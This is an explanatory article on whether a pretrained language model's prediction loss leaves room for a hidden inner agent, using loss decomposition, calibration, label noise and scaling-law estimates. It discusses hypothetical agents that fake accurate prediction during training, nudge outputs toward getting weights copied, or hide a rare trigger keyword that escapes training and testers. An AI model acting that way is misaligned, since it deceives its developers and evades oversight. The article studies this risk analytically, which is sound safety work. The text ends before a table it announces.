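# Whether the prediction errors of language models leave room for a hidden inner agent

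## What is the argument that a near-perfect predictor cannot hide an inner agent?

A language model is a computer program, in practice a large neural network, that estimates which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict a very large, fixed collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. In later stages, called fine-tuning, they adjust the network so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

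Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry that pretraining could produce a network containing a goal-directed process with aims that nobody chose. This process would predict text accurately almost all the time, but depart from prediction when doing so would serve its aims. A common answer is that such a process would reduce predictive accuracy, and that training selects so strongly for accuracy that the process would not survive. Critics reply that no model predicts perfectly, and that a small or rare departure might be hidden among its errors.

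### Pretraining and log loss

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.60, "mug" 0.20 and "pot" 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over all other tokens. The training program then computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, if that token is "cup", 1.61 if it is "mug" and 3.00 if it is "pot". These losses are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

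Under this way of scoring, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose "cup" follows those words 60 per cent of the time, and the only question is whether the next token is "cup" or something else. A network that gives "cup" a probability of 0.60 has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.673 nats. The average loss is 0.696 nats at a probability of 0.70 and 0.693 at 0.50. Even a network that predicts the true frequency has some loss, because the sentence could have continued differently.

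Gradient descent improves the network by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. For each batch of text, the training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network predicts. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likens next-token prediction to the way people learn, and the companies that design the models to evolution. Training reshapes the network into a form that would have predicted the text efficiently, but it does not specify what the computation inside looks like. For example, a network can answer a sum correctly without containing anything resembling the thought "which token is likely here?"

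The network's predictions do not change its training text. Whatever probability the network gives to "mug", the sentence still ends with "cup", and the next sentence stays the same. The network therefore gains nothing by predicting badly now in order to make later text easier to predict.

### Inner agents and simulated characters

A pretrained network can produce purposeful text without having a purpose of its own. If a blackmailer in a crime novel writes to a banker, the network has to represent what the blackmailer wants and how he would try to get it in order to predict the letter well, and it will assign high probability to threats. The purpose belongs to a simulated character, meaning a person or agent whose text the model predicts and whose goals show in the output because accurate prediction requires it.

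An inner agent is a goal-directed computation that the network has learned and whose goal is distinct from the goals of any character. For example, a network might contain a computation that works towards getting the network's weights copied onto more machines. When the network is predicting the text of a bread recipe, this computation might move some probability towards a sentence that would get the reader to copy a file, even though nothing in the recipe calls for that sentence. This makes the output a deviation, which is a distribution that departs from the model's best available prediction in a way that serves the inner agent's goal.

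The dispute is about inner agents of this second kind. Almost everyone in it accepts that a capable model can simulate dangerous characters.

### The argument and its premises

*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the argument most emphatically. Its author, who disclaims expertise in any related field, describes language models as the most heavily optimised things that have ever existed, and says they are optimised only to predict the next token. The post calls a simulated character a "mask" (the author later preferred "simulacra") and calls what lies under the mask "That-Which-Predicts". In one example, the network contains full knowledge that it will be permanently shut down unless its next token is "no". If the character it is predicting would reply "never gonna give you up", the network outputs the first token of that line and is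 shut down. If the character knows about the threat and would say "no", the network outputs "no".

Stripped of its imagery, the near-perfect-prediction argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training brings the loss close to the attainable minimum.
2. Any departure from prediction raises the loss.
3. Training removes what raises the loss.
4. So no inner agent departs from prediction.

The claim that the loss ends up close to its minimum is empirical, and the post supports it only indirectly. Its author points to the amount of optimisation, compares it with the amount behind living organisms, and admits to not having done the calculations. A great deal of optimisation can still stop well short of the best possible prediction, so the claim would have to be checked against the loss itself.

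Departures from the best prediction raise the loss almost by definition because, as the teacup example shows, any probability other than the true frequency gives a higher loss on average. A real model's probabilities are somewhat wrong, so a nudge could by luck move one of them closer to the truth. But a computation whose nudges reliably did so would simply be part of the predictor. In the comments, the author adds that a goal can affect behaviour only through the tokens the model outputs, so a goal that the current character doesn't share has to move those tokens away from what the character would write.

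The argument depends mostly on the claim that training removes whatever raises the loss. The author holds that a separate internal goal must cause no deviations, since training would otherwise have "squashed" it. The fixed text matters here because sacrificing accuracy now can never bring a benefit later in training. But the claim does not specify how large a rise in loss must be, or how often it must occur, before training acts on it.

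The post is also more cautious in a footnote than in its body. In the body, the author writes that the model will not deviate, "not ever", even after a million years of training on a computer the size of a solar system. The footnote, which covers inner agents, calls a deviating one only "unlikely", and only when a model is trained on fixed text as a single, tightly connected whole. The author is less confident about systems that learn by interacting with the world, and sets fine-tuning aside. When pressed by a commenter, the author conceded that the original argument was not that strong without further assumptions, but stood by the conclusion.

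*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, opens with a related argument about algorithms that train on human behaviour in order to imitate it. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation on both counts, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They conclude that anyone who claims otherwise should provide a rigorous argument, and they rebut six attempts, including the argument that a deceptive agent could form inside the learner.

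*No, really, it predicts next tokens* concerns every departure from prediction, however harmless, in a model of all kinds of text. Cohen and Hutter consider a learner that imitates people, and they claim only that extinction after a loss of control is very unlikely. They also treat the imitated character as safe, since a faithful imitation of a human does what humans do. According to *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, however, if a mask would output text intended to take over the world, the model will too. A pretrained language model only partly fits Cohen and Hutter's description, because its training text includes software output and fiction about machines conquering the world as well as the ordinary behaviour of people.

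A takeover would be a severe failure of imitation when it happened, but training lowers the average error over trillions of tokens, and that average could remain very low despite the takeover. Concluding that advanced imitators never fail in this way, just because they imitate well, therefore requires a further premise about rare events.

Even if all three premises hold, the argument rules out only an inner agent that departs from prediction. It doesn't rule out one that predicts perfectly for reasons of its own. A commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated this with the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an agent with one arbitrary aim, here filling the world with paperclips. If such an agent believed it was in training and that gradient descent would destroy it for predicting badly, it would predict next tokens rather well. The post's author replied that training would favour the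 parts that do the predicting and wear away the useless thoughts about paperclips.

Another commenter questioned whether the conclusion has a clear meaning outside the training text. For a passage that occurs often in training, "it predicts the next token" means that the model's probabilities roughly match the observed frequencies. For an input unlike anything in the training text, there are no frequencies to match, so nobody can say which continuation would be a departure from prediction.

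The longest exchange under the post was about the distinction between the character and the network. A third commenter imagined asking someone to play a man named John and then asking John for the best move in a chess position. If John answers correctly, the chess skill is the actor's. Likewise, the commenter argued, a network that can simulate a brilliant planner must contain machinery that can plan, and the loss constrains the output of that machinery but does not determine what goal it ends up with. The author partly agreed, revising the picture so that the network builds a temporary internal model of whatever process is writing the text, and the machinery that builds this model could in principle have its own goal. But the author maintained that the goal training would reinforce in such machinery is to make the internal model as accurate as possible for the next token only.

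### The reply: a keyword with a chance of one in a trillion

In the reply most relevant to the loss, a commenter wrote that a tiny prediction error is enough to hide a great deal of goal-directedness. The commenter's example is a model with a one in a trillion chance per token of saying a certain keyword. Once the keyword appears in its input, the model stops predicting and acts as a paperclip maximiser.

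One could describe this as another character, which the model adopts when it reads the keyword, and the commenter anticipated that answer. Suppose instead that the maximiser runs all the time, examines each situation, and emits the keyword when it finds an exceptionally good opportunity. Then a goal outside the character is steering the model, even though it has almost no influence on the output at nearly every token.

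The example works because pretraining scores only the probabilities that the network assigns to existing text, and the network never acts on its own output. If the keyword never occurs in that text, the behaviour it would trigger is never scored, however outrageous it is. The only increase in loss comes from the tiny probability that the network gives to the keyword. In the selective version, the inner computation emits the keyword when an opportunity arises, so the keyword's probability is high in those few situations and practically zero elsewhere, and one in a trillion is the average. A passage of training text that looked like such an opportunity would produce a large loss on one token.

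The author did not dispute that so small an error could hide a goal, but argued that gradient descent would never build such an arrangement because it adds only what improves prediction. A designer could build it deliberately. The disagreement is then about how a hidden goal would arise, rather than how much room the loss leaves for one. Later in the thread on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, the author conceded that a hidden goal might persist if it came to exist.

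The author also conceded that tight optimisation, which keeps the model's output close to the best prediction on the training text, may still allow small or rare deviations. The author wrote that small deviations are no worry as far as a takeover is concerned, but rare ones "might be a concern". A small, frequent deviation shifts the probabilities slightly on many tokens and would seldom change a word in any single conversation. A rare, large deviation leaves almost all text untouched but departs grossly from prediction at one point, as in the keyword example. The author gives no argument for dismissing small, frequent deviations, and a slight bias in one direction could matter in a system that writes for millions of people.

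The author argued that most rare failures would not be dangerous, because they would be errors that serve no goal. A model that considered whether to deceive on every token would need machinery for deception as well as for honest prediction, and training would remove the surplus. The remaining concern was a model whose goal coincides with prediction on nearly all inputs but differs on a few unusual ones. Training might have corrected the mismatch only where it showed, or the model might need some rare insight before its goal led it to do anything other than predict. The author thought this unlikely, because a goal that concerns only the next token is simpler than one that concerns the world, but named it as perhaps the most likely way for the whole argument to fail.

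### Slack in training

*On "slack" in training*, a section of Carlsmith's longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, defines slack as the degree to which training leaves room for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Carlsmith compares a low-slack firm, which dismisses any employee who falls behind in generating profit, with a high-slack firm, where people drink martinis at lunch, pursue projects barely related to the business, and need only bring in some money sometimes. The objection that a proposed kind of model would score less than its abilities permit is strong when slack is low and weak when slack is high.

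The near-perfect-prediction argument is in effect a claim that pretraining has almost no slack. Carlsmith's view gives it some support, since pretraining looks to him "naively" like a lower-slack regime than fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. He also thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data. But he admits that he has no good way to make the idea of slack much more precise and that it may prove misleading. The comparison with reinforcement learning also doesn't show whether pretraining has little enough slack to exclude a rare deviation.

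Low slack also has a limit. Training pressure acts only on what the model does with the inputs it receives, so it doesn't act on a goal that would affect behavior only on other inputs. Carlsmith imagines training that rewards a model for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that seeks gold of any kind scores just as well as one that seeks coins, however intense the pressure. Training distinguishes between them only if someone adds another gold object, such as a gold cupcake.

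For pretraining, the natural version of Carlsmith's idea is loss slack, which is how much loss a deviation can add before training removes it or people notice it. This differs from the gap between a model's loss and the best attainable loss. Even when a model predicts far from perfectly, training may still correct a particular deviation, because the remaining errors come from what the network cannot learn, while it could easily unlearn what causes the deviation.

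### Three meanings of "undetected"

Loss slack depends on who or what is supposed to detect a deviation, and "undetected" has three meanings in this debate. Gradient descent observes nothing, so the word is figurative there and means that the weight updates do not shrink the deviation. This can happen because the deviation adds too little loss to the sampled training batches, or because any small change that weakened it would also make useful predictions worse. Gradient descent can remove a deviation that no person knows about.

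People who read loss figures can detect much less than gradient descent can. They usually have one average over a great many tokens, which they compare with earlier points in the same run or with a forecast of the loss. They miss a deviation that moves the average by less than the ordinary uncertainty in that comparison. Gradient descent follows the effect of each weight and needs no forecast, so it could be gradually removing a deviation that no reader of the loss curve would suspect.

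Testers who examine outputs may never look at the loss. They prompt the model, read or automatically screen what it writes, and look for text that the context does not explain. A deviation that barely changes the average loss can be obvious to them if it produces one strange sentence on a common kind of prompt. The keyword is much harder to find. If a model had a one in a trillion chance of producing it at each token, a tester who sampled a million tokens would have about one chance in a million of seeing it. If the inner computation acts only on an exceptional opportunity, sampling more ordinary text hardly helps, and the tester has to present a situation that the computation classifies as a real one.

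## Which parts of the prediction loss leave room for deviation?

A language model's average loss is the sum of the loss from its mistakes and the loss that no predictor could avoid. So an average loss of 2 nats per token doesn't mean that an inner agent has 2 nats of room to deviate. To find out how much a deviation would add to the loss, one has to separate the two parts and look at how each changes when the model's probabilities shift.

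### Splitting the loss

Take a single position in the text. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next, given everything before it, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is −ln q(y) when y occurs, so the average loss at this position is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

where Σ stands for a sum over every token in the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p(y) ln p(y), gives

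L(q) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The sum without q is the entropy of the next token. It depends only on the text, so no change to the model can reduce it. The sum with q is the KL divergence, KL(p||q), which is the extra loss from predicting with q when the text follows p. Averaged over all positions, the entropy is the irreducible loss and the KL divergence is the reducible loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) write the loss in this form in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* and add that the reducible part is zero only when q equals p.

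The KL divergence can't be negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z is 1. Setting z = q(y)/p(y) shows that −KL(p||q) is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is zero because each set of probabilities adds up to one. In the teacup example, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.673 nats, which is the entropy. A model that gives "cup" a probability of 0.70 has an extra loss of 0.023 nats, which is the KL divergence.

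Prediction loss divides exactly into entropy and reducible error, but the loss figure alone doesn't show how much of it is each. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence is certain that it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models from around 2016 gave the councilmen and the demonstrators roughly equal probability. Equal probabilities produce a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, all of it reducible.

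Now suppose the text is a record of fair coin tosses and the model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.50 each. The loss is again 0.69 nats, but here all of it is entropy. Arora and Goyal conclude that separating entropy from the rest of the loss requires people who know how predictable the text is, so the sizes of the two parts in real models are estimates.

### Entropy

When heads and tails are equally plausible outcomes of a coin toss, an inner agent might seem able to pick whichever suits it without being noticed. A person writing a letter can similarly send a signal by choosing between two equally natural words, and no reader would suspect anything.

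In ordinary use, the network only outputs probabilities, and separate software, the sampler, draws a token at random according to them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this into a formal account of text generation, in which the randomness of each draw is independent, given the input, of the text that the model is supposed to produce. An inner agent that wants "heads" can only raise the probability of "heads", and pretraining scores that probability.

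Suppose a model predicting a fair coin flip moves the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.51. Its loss falls by 0.0198 nats when the coin lands heads and rises by 0.0202 when it lands tails, so the average loss rises by only 0.0002 nats. Moving the probability to 0.60 instead raises the average loss by 0.020 nats, about a hundred times as much for ten times the shift. Moving it to 0.99 raises the average loss by 1.61 nats.

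So entropy doesn't let an inner agent deviate without raising the average loss. Even a perfect prediction of the coin has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss, and any deviation adds to that average. Still, a small shift in probability adds much less loss on an unpredictable token than on a predictable one. If the next token is certain, moving one percentage point of probability to another token adds −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats, which is about fifty times what the same shift adds on the coin.

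A shift that barely raises the loss can also have a large effect. Some people set the sampler to always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Shifting the probability of "heads" from 0.50 to 0.51 then produces "heads" on every toss, although it adds only 0.0002 nats per toss to the pretraining loss. This works only where two tokens are almost tied.

Entropy mainly helps a deviation escape people's notice. Since nobody knows the irreducible loss exactly, nobody can subtract it from a model's loss to check whether the remainder is suspiciously large. The randomness of text also makes measured losses vary from sample to sample.

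### What a small shift costs a perfect predictor

The coin figures follow from a general formula. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, so that q = p, we can shift them by multiplying the probability of each token y by 1 + εh(y). The function h is positive for tokens that the shift favours and negative for the others, and the small number ε sets the size of the shift. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so the average of h under p, written E_p[h], must be zero.

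The shift changes the loss on token y by −ln(1 + εh(y)). For small x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, so the average change is

−εE_p[h] + (ε²/2)E_p[h²]

Since E_p[h] is zero, only (ε²/2)E_p[h²] remains. *Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2012), a work on information theory, derives the same expression in a different notation. It writes the shift as an amount added to each probability, so the expression becomes half the sum, over the tokens, of that amount squared divided by the original probability.

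A small shift away from a perfect prediction lowers the loss when a favoured token occurs and raises it when another token occurs. On average, these changes nearly cancel, but every such shift still raises the average loss by about half the average squared relative change in the probabilities. Halving a shift therefore divides the increase by about four.

If one token's probability moves from its true value p to p + δ and the other probabilities keep their relative proportions, the formula becomes δ²/(2p(1 − p)). The table compares it with the exact KL divergence.

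| True probability of the token | Model's probability after the shift | Cost by the formula (nats) | Exact cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0051 | 0.0031 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0026 | 0.0039 |
| almost 0 | 1% | does not apply | 0.0101 |

The approximation is good when the shift is small relative to the token's own probability, and poor when the probability doubles or halves. In the terms of *Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020), the formula is a local approximation of the KL divergence, not an upper bound, and it can be too high or too low. For a token that almost never occurs, the added loss is roughly the amount of probability moved, not its square, so halving the shift only halves the added loss. Small, frequent deviations therefore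 add a relatively large amount of loss when they affect rare tokens.

### When the model is already wrong

No real model has q = p. Some of a model's errors remain because the network is too small to represent a pattern, and others because the training data contain too little evidence of it. Majumdar treats these as separate terms, one that shrinks as the network grows and one that shrinks as the training data increase. Both are approximation error in the broad sense, the loss that remains because the model is finite and its training imperfect.

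The same calculation works for an imperfect model, with one difference. Multiply each of the model's probabilities by 1 + εh(y). For the new probabilities to add up to one, the average of h under the model's own distribution q must be zero. But the tokens still occur with their true probabilities p, so the average change in loss is again

−εE_p[h] + (ε²/2)E_p[h²]

and this time nothing forces E_p[h] to be zero. It is positive if the shift favours tokens that the model underrates, and negative if the shift favours tokens that the model overrates. The change in loss can therefore be negative, zero or positive.

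Suppose only "cup" and "mug" can come next, "cup" is right 60 per cent of the time, and the model gives each a probability of 0.50. An inner agent that favours "cup" raises the probability of "cup" to 0.51, so h is +1 for "cup" and −1 for "mug", and ε is 0.02. E_p[h] is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and E_p[h²] is 1. The change in loss is −0.0040 + 0.0002, so the loss falls by 0.0038 nats. If the agent favours "mug" instead, the loss rises by 0.0042 nats. If the two words were in fact equally likely, the same shift would raise the loss by 0.0002 nats.

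Approximation error thus leaves more room for some shifts, which lower the loss, and less for the opposite shifts, which in this case raise it about twenty times as much as they would for a perfect predictor. For very small shifts, the term in ε dominates the term in ε², so the effect on the loss depends mostly on whether the shift lines up with the model's existing errors.

The agent that favours "cup" can raise the word's probability beyond 0.51. The loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 0.60, the word's true frequency, then rises and returns to its starting value at a little over 0.69. Comparing the model at 0.69 with the model at 0.50 would therefore show no increase in loss, even though the agent has pushed the probability well above the true frequency.

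That comparison is misleading, though, because both versions have a loss 0.020 nats higher than a model that gives "cup" a probability of 0.60. If the network can output 0.60, raising the probability to 0.69 adds the full 0.020 nats to its loss. An existing error can offset the loss added by a deviation only if the network could not have corrected the error without the deviation.

### Errors that look like coin tosses

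So it matters what kind of errors remain after training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". After "out of", a trigram model has no access to the first word. If the sentences are equally common, its best prediction is a probability of 0.50 each for "her" and "his". A reader who has seen the first word knows which one comes next, so the model's entire loss of 0.69 nats on that word is reducible.

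Now suppose something in the model raises the probability of "his" to 0.51 in both sentences. The loss falls by 0.0198 nats in the sentence about a man and rises by 0.0202 nats in the sentence about a woman, so the average loss rises by 0.0002 nats, the same as for the coin. The model's errors in the two sentences are large but point in opposite directions, so making the same shift in both cannot reduce the average loss. To reduce it, the shift would have to depend on whether the sentence began with "He" or "She", and a model that could make that distinction would simply predict better.

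Lack of data has a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A good predictor that has no evidence about a date spreads its probability over the calendar, as it would if the date were random, so its errors don't lean in any direction that an inner agent could use.

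Both examples involve calibration. A model is calibrated if tokens it gives a probability of 0.70 occur 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is much weaker than perfect prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language is fully calibrated. They show that the reducible loss of a calibrated model consists of information in the preceding text that the model fails to use.

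Across all the positions where a fully calibrated model outputs one particular set of probabilities, the tokens that follow have exactly those frequencies. If the shift is the same at all these positions, the average of h is therefore zero and the term in ε disappears. The shift then raises the loss by (ε²/2)E[h²], as it would for a perfect predictor, even if approximation error accounts for a large share of the model's loss.

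### Are pretrained models calibrated?

Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a trained model to assign about the right total probability to a group of outputs. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every output in the group by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the model's total probability for the group minus the group's true probability. Lowering s slightly therefore reduces the loss if the model gives the group too much probability, and raising s slightly reduces it if the model gives too little. If the model can make this adjustment and small changes no longer reduce the loss, its total for the group must be about right. Kalai and colleagues apply this to the group of outputs whose probability exceeds a threshold, but the calculation is the same for any group, including one that an inner agent would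 like to promote.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea to the meaning of whole answers. In their example, a model that is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but only 60 per cent accurate could lower its loss by making its top answer less probable whenever its confidence is 70 per cent. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume without proof that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

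Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments support the assumption within limits. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, with half a billion to 70 billion weights, on four sets of questions. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Fine-tuned models were not reliably calibrated either. The researchers suggest that to correct overconfidence, a network must compute how likely it is to end up with each answer before it starts writing. They argue that this correction is hard to learn when a long chain of reasoning precedes the answer, because the answer is then hard to foresee.

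Errors in a consistent direction therefore seem most likely to survive where the network can't easily detect them. An inner agent would be limited too, since it would be part of the same network and would have to detect the errors to exploit them. But it could still benefit by luck, if a bias towards certain words happened to offset an error that training had not corrected.

Researchers can test how much error of this kind is left by adjusting a finished model's probabilities and measuring how far the loss falls on new text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for 45 publicly available models, and the loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent. For a set of smaller models that predict text one character at a time, it fell by less than 1 per cent of the estimated reducible loss. Simple adjustments therefore reduce the loss only slightly. However, 0.34 per cent of a loss of 2 nats is 0.007 nats,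 which is more than thirty times the loss added by moving the coin-toss prediction from 0.50 to 0.51. The result does not settle whether a more complicated adjustment would reduce the loss further.

Another, more complicated mismatch can arise between a model's entropy over its own generations and its log loss on real text. If the two differ, the model's text is more or less random than its performance on human text warrants. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts the model step by step to bring them together, and proves that each step also reduces the log loss. A shift in the direction of these adjustments would therefore line up with an existing error.

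### Errors in the text

Training text contains typing errors, false claims and faulty code. Engineers call these label noise, because training treats the token that actually comes next as the correct answer, even when it is wrong. Label noise is part of p, the distribution the model is trained to match, so it isn't a third part of the loss alongside entropy and KL divergence. It usually increases the entropy.

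If 99 per cent of the training passages that name the capital of Australia give Canberra and 1 per cent give Sydney, the best prediction gives Sydney a probability of 0.01. A model that predicts this has no reducible loss at this point, even though it names the wrong city in 1 per cent of samples. If the model were more accurate than its text and gave Sydney a probability of only 0.001, its loss would be 0.014 nats higher.

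Now suppose that an inner agent wants people to believe the answer is Sydney, and raises its probability from 1 to 2 per cent. In the 99 per cent of cases where the text has Canberra, the loss goes up, which adds 0.01005 nats to the average. In the 1 per cent where the text has Sydney, doubling the probability reduces the loss by ln 2, which takes 0.00693 off the average. The average loss therefore rises by about 0.003 nats. If the agent gave the extra percentage point to Helsinki instead, which the text almost never names as the capital of Australia, almost nothing would offset the increase and the average loss would rise by about 0.010 nats.

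Label noise thus doesn't let a model deviate without increasing its loss, but in this example, making an existing error more likely increases the loss about a third as much as introducing a new one. Label noise also provides an innocent explanation for the error, since a person who sees the model answer "Sydney" once can't tell whether the model reproduced a common mistake at its usual rate or slightly above it.

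Faulty code is a more worrying case, since an inner agent might want to plant weaknesses in software. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 real defects from Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line. They compared the line each model wrote next with the original faulty line and the programmers' later correction. On average, the models produced about 151 correct completions and 149 faulty ones. Of the faulty completions, 44 per cent were identical to the historical bug, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o the figure was 83 per cent.

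These results show that models reproduce specific errors, probably because the faulty versions are in their training text. They don't show that the models do so at the right rate, which determines the loss. Guo and colleagues also included several fine-tuned models, so the percentages don't describe pretraining alone.

Tracing an error to the training text doesn't always settle its cause either. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts language models' false statements into three groups: those where the correct fact was in the pretraining data, those where an incorrect version was there or the fact was taken out of context, and those where neither version was there. A false statement can belong to more than one group. For example, the data may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites claiming he was born in Kenya.

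The prediction loss rewards a model for working out how reliable a writer is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses this in a simplified setting where a passage is either truthful, and gives the correct answer, or unreliable, and gives an answer picked at random. Suppose that 90 per cent of passages are truthful and there are 100 possible answers. A model that can't tell which kind it is reading has an average loss of at least 0.78 nats on the answer. A model that can tell, and has memorised the correct answers, has a loss of zero on the truthful passages and ln 100 on the unreliable ones, for an average of 0.46 nats.

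Telling the passages apart changes how much loss a false answer adds in each kind of passage. For the model that can't tell them apart, raising the probability of one particular wrong answer by a percentage point adds about 0.008 nats everywhere. For the model that can, it adds 0.010 nats in truthful passages, where that answer never appears, and 0.003 in unreliable ones, where it appears 1 per cent of the time. Better prediction therefore raises the average loss added by this deviation from 0.0077 to 0.0094 nats, and lowers it only in text that is already full of errors.

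## How far are current models from the best possible prediction?

Researchers can measure a language model's loss by running it on text, but they have to estimate the reducible loss because nobody knows the text's entropy. By the most recent estimate, the best pretrained model with public weights has a loss of about 1.5 nats per token on ordinary web pages, of which about 0.07 nats is reducible. The 0.07 figure comes from an extrapolation, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0 to about 0.33 nats.

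### Shannon's guessing game

The first estimates of the entropy of English relied on human readers. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon showed a subject a stretch of text and asked for the next letter. The subject guessed until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. A hypothetical twin who would make the same guesses could reconstruct the text from the list of guess counts alone, so the list carries as much information as the text. The frequencies of the counts therefore set limits on the entropy per letter.

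A character chosen at random from 26 letters and a space carries about 4.8 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) puts Shannon's estimate for printed English at about 1 bit per character, which means that roughly 80 per cent of it is redundant. Later experimenters got tighter limits on this figure by asking people to bet on the next letter instead of guessing it.

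A language model does nearly the same task as Shannon's subjects, except that it gives a probability to every token. Zhong and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, over 925 short stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. They count three to four characters per token, which makes this about 1 bit per character, in line with Shannon's estimate. But the best loss on recent web text is now 0.48 bits per character. Comparing that figure with Shannon's isn't fair, since web pages are easier to predict than fiction and the models see far more of the preceding text than his subjects did. Still, it shows that 1 bit per character is not the floor for all English.

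The same problem affects any estimate that uses a predictor's performance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use trained models to estimate entropy and note that a model's loss is only an upper bound on it. The two are equal only in the limit of unlimited data and a sufficiently capable model. Even a good predictor's loss could be much higher than the entropy.

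### The floor in a scaling law

Researchers extrapolate to estimate how far the loss could fall below that of existing models. As developers enlarge a model and its training text, the loss falls along a smooth, gradually flattening curve called a scaling law. If the curve keeps its shape, the level it approaches is an estimate of the irreducible loss.

The best-known example is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N weights and a training text of D tokens, it gives the loss in nats per token as

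L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss. Arora and Goyal print it as 1.61, but this doesn't affect the reducible loss, which is the sum of the other two terms. Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the term for model size is 0.08 and the term for data is 0.16, so the reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token out of a total of 1.94.

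Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from DeepMind's published plots and found that the original coefficients fit them poorly. Their fit has a floor of about 1.82, a size term of 482/N^0.348 and a data term of 2,085/D^0.366. For the same model, the size and data terms are each about 0.08, so the reducible loss is 0.16 and the total is 1.97. The two fits describe the same experiments and differ by only 2 per cent on the total loss, but the reducible loss is about a third lower in the newer fit. An error in the floor that hardly affects forecasts of the total loss can therefore greatly change the estimate of how much room is left above the floor.

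### A newer estimate on recent text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues offer the most current estimate. They scored 77 public model checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) on the same 96 passages from the August 2026 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To limit overlap with the models' training data, they kept only pages that mentioned a date between June and August, though they acknowledge that older quotations and boilerplate may remain. They also took one page per group of websites to limit differences between publishers. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, and the researchers scored its predictions after the first 64.

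Different models cut text into different tokens, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report loss per byte, or about one character of English. The pretrained model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.3337 nats per byte.

They estimated the floor from five families of smaller models, using 28 groups of models that differed in size, training text or random starting point. They assumed that the loss in each family is a floor, shared by all five families, plus two terms that shrink as the models grow. The best-fitting floor was 0.3173 nats per byte, and floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. Since the floor can't be higher than a loss that some model has already achieved, they lowered the top of the range to 0.3337.

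The table converts these figures to tokens at 4.5 bytes per token. The scored passages averaged 4.7 to 4.9 bytes per token, depending on the model family, so the true per-token figures are about 4 to 9 per cent higher.

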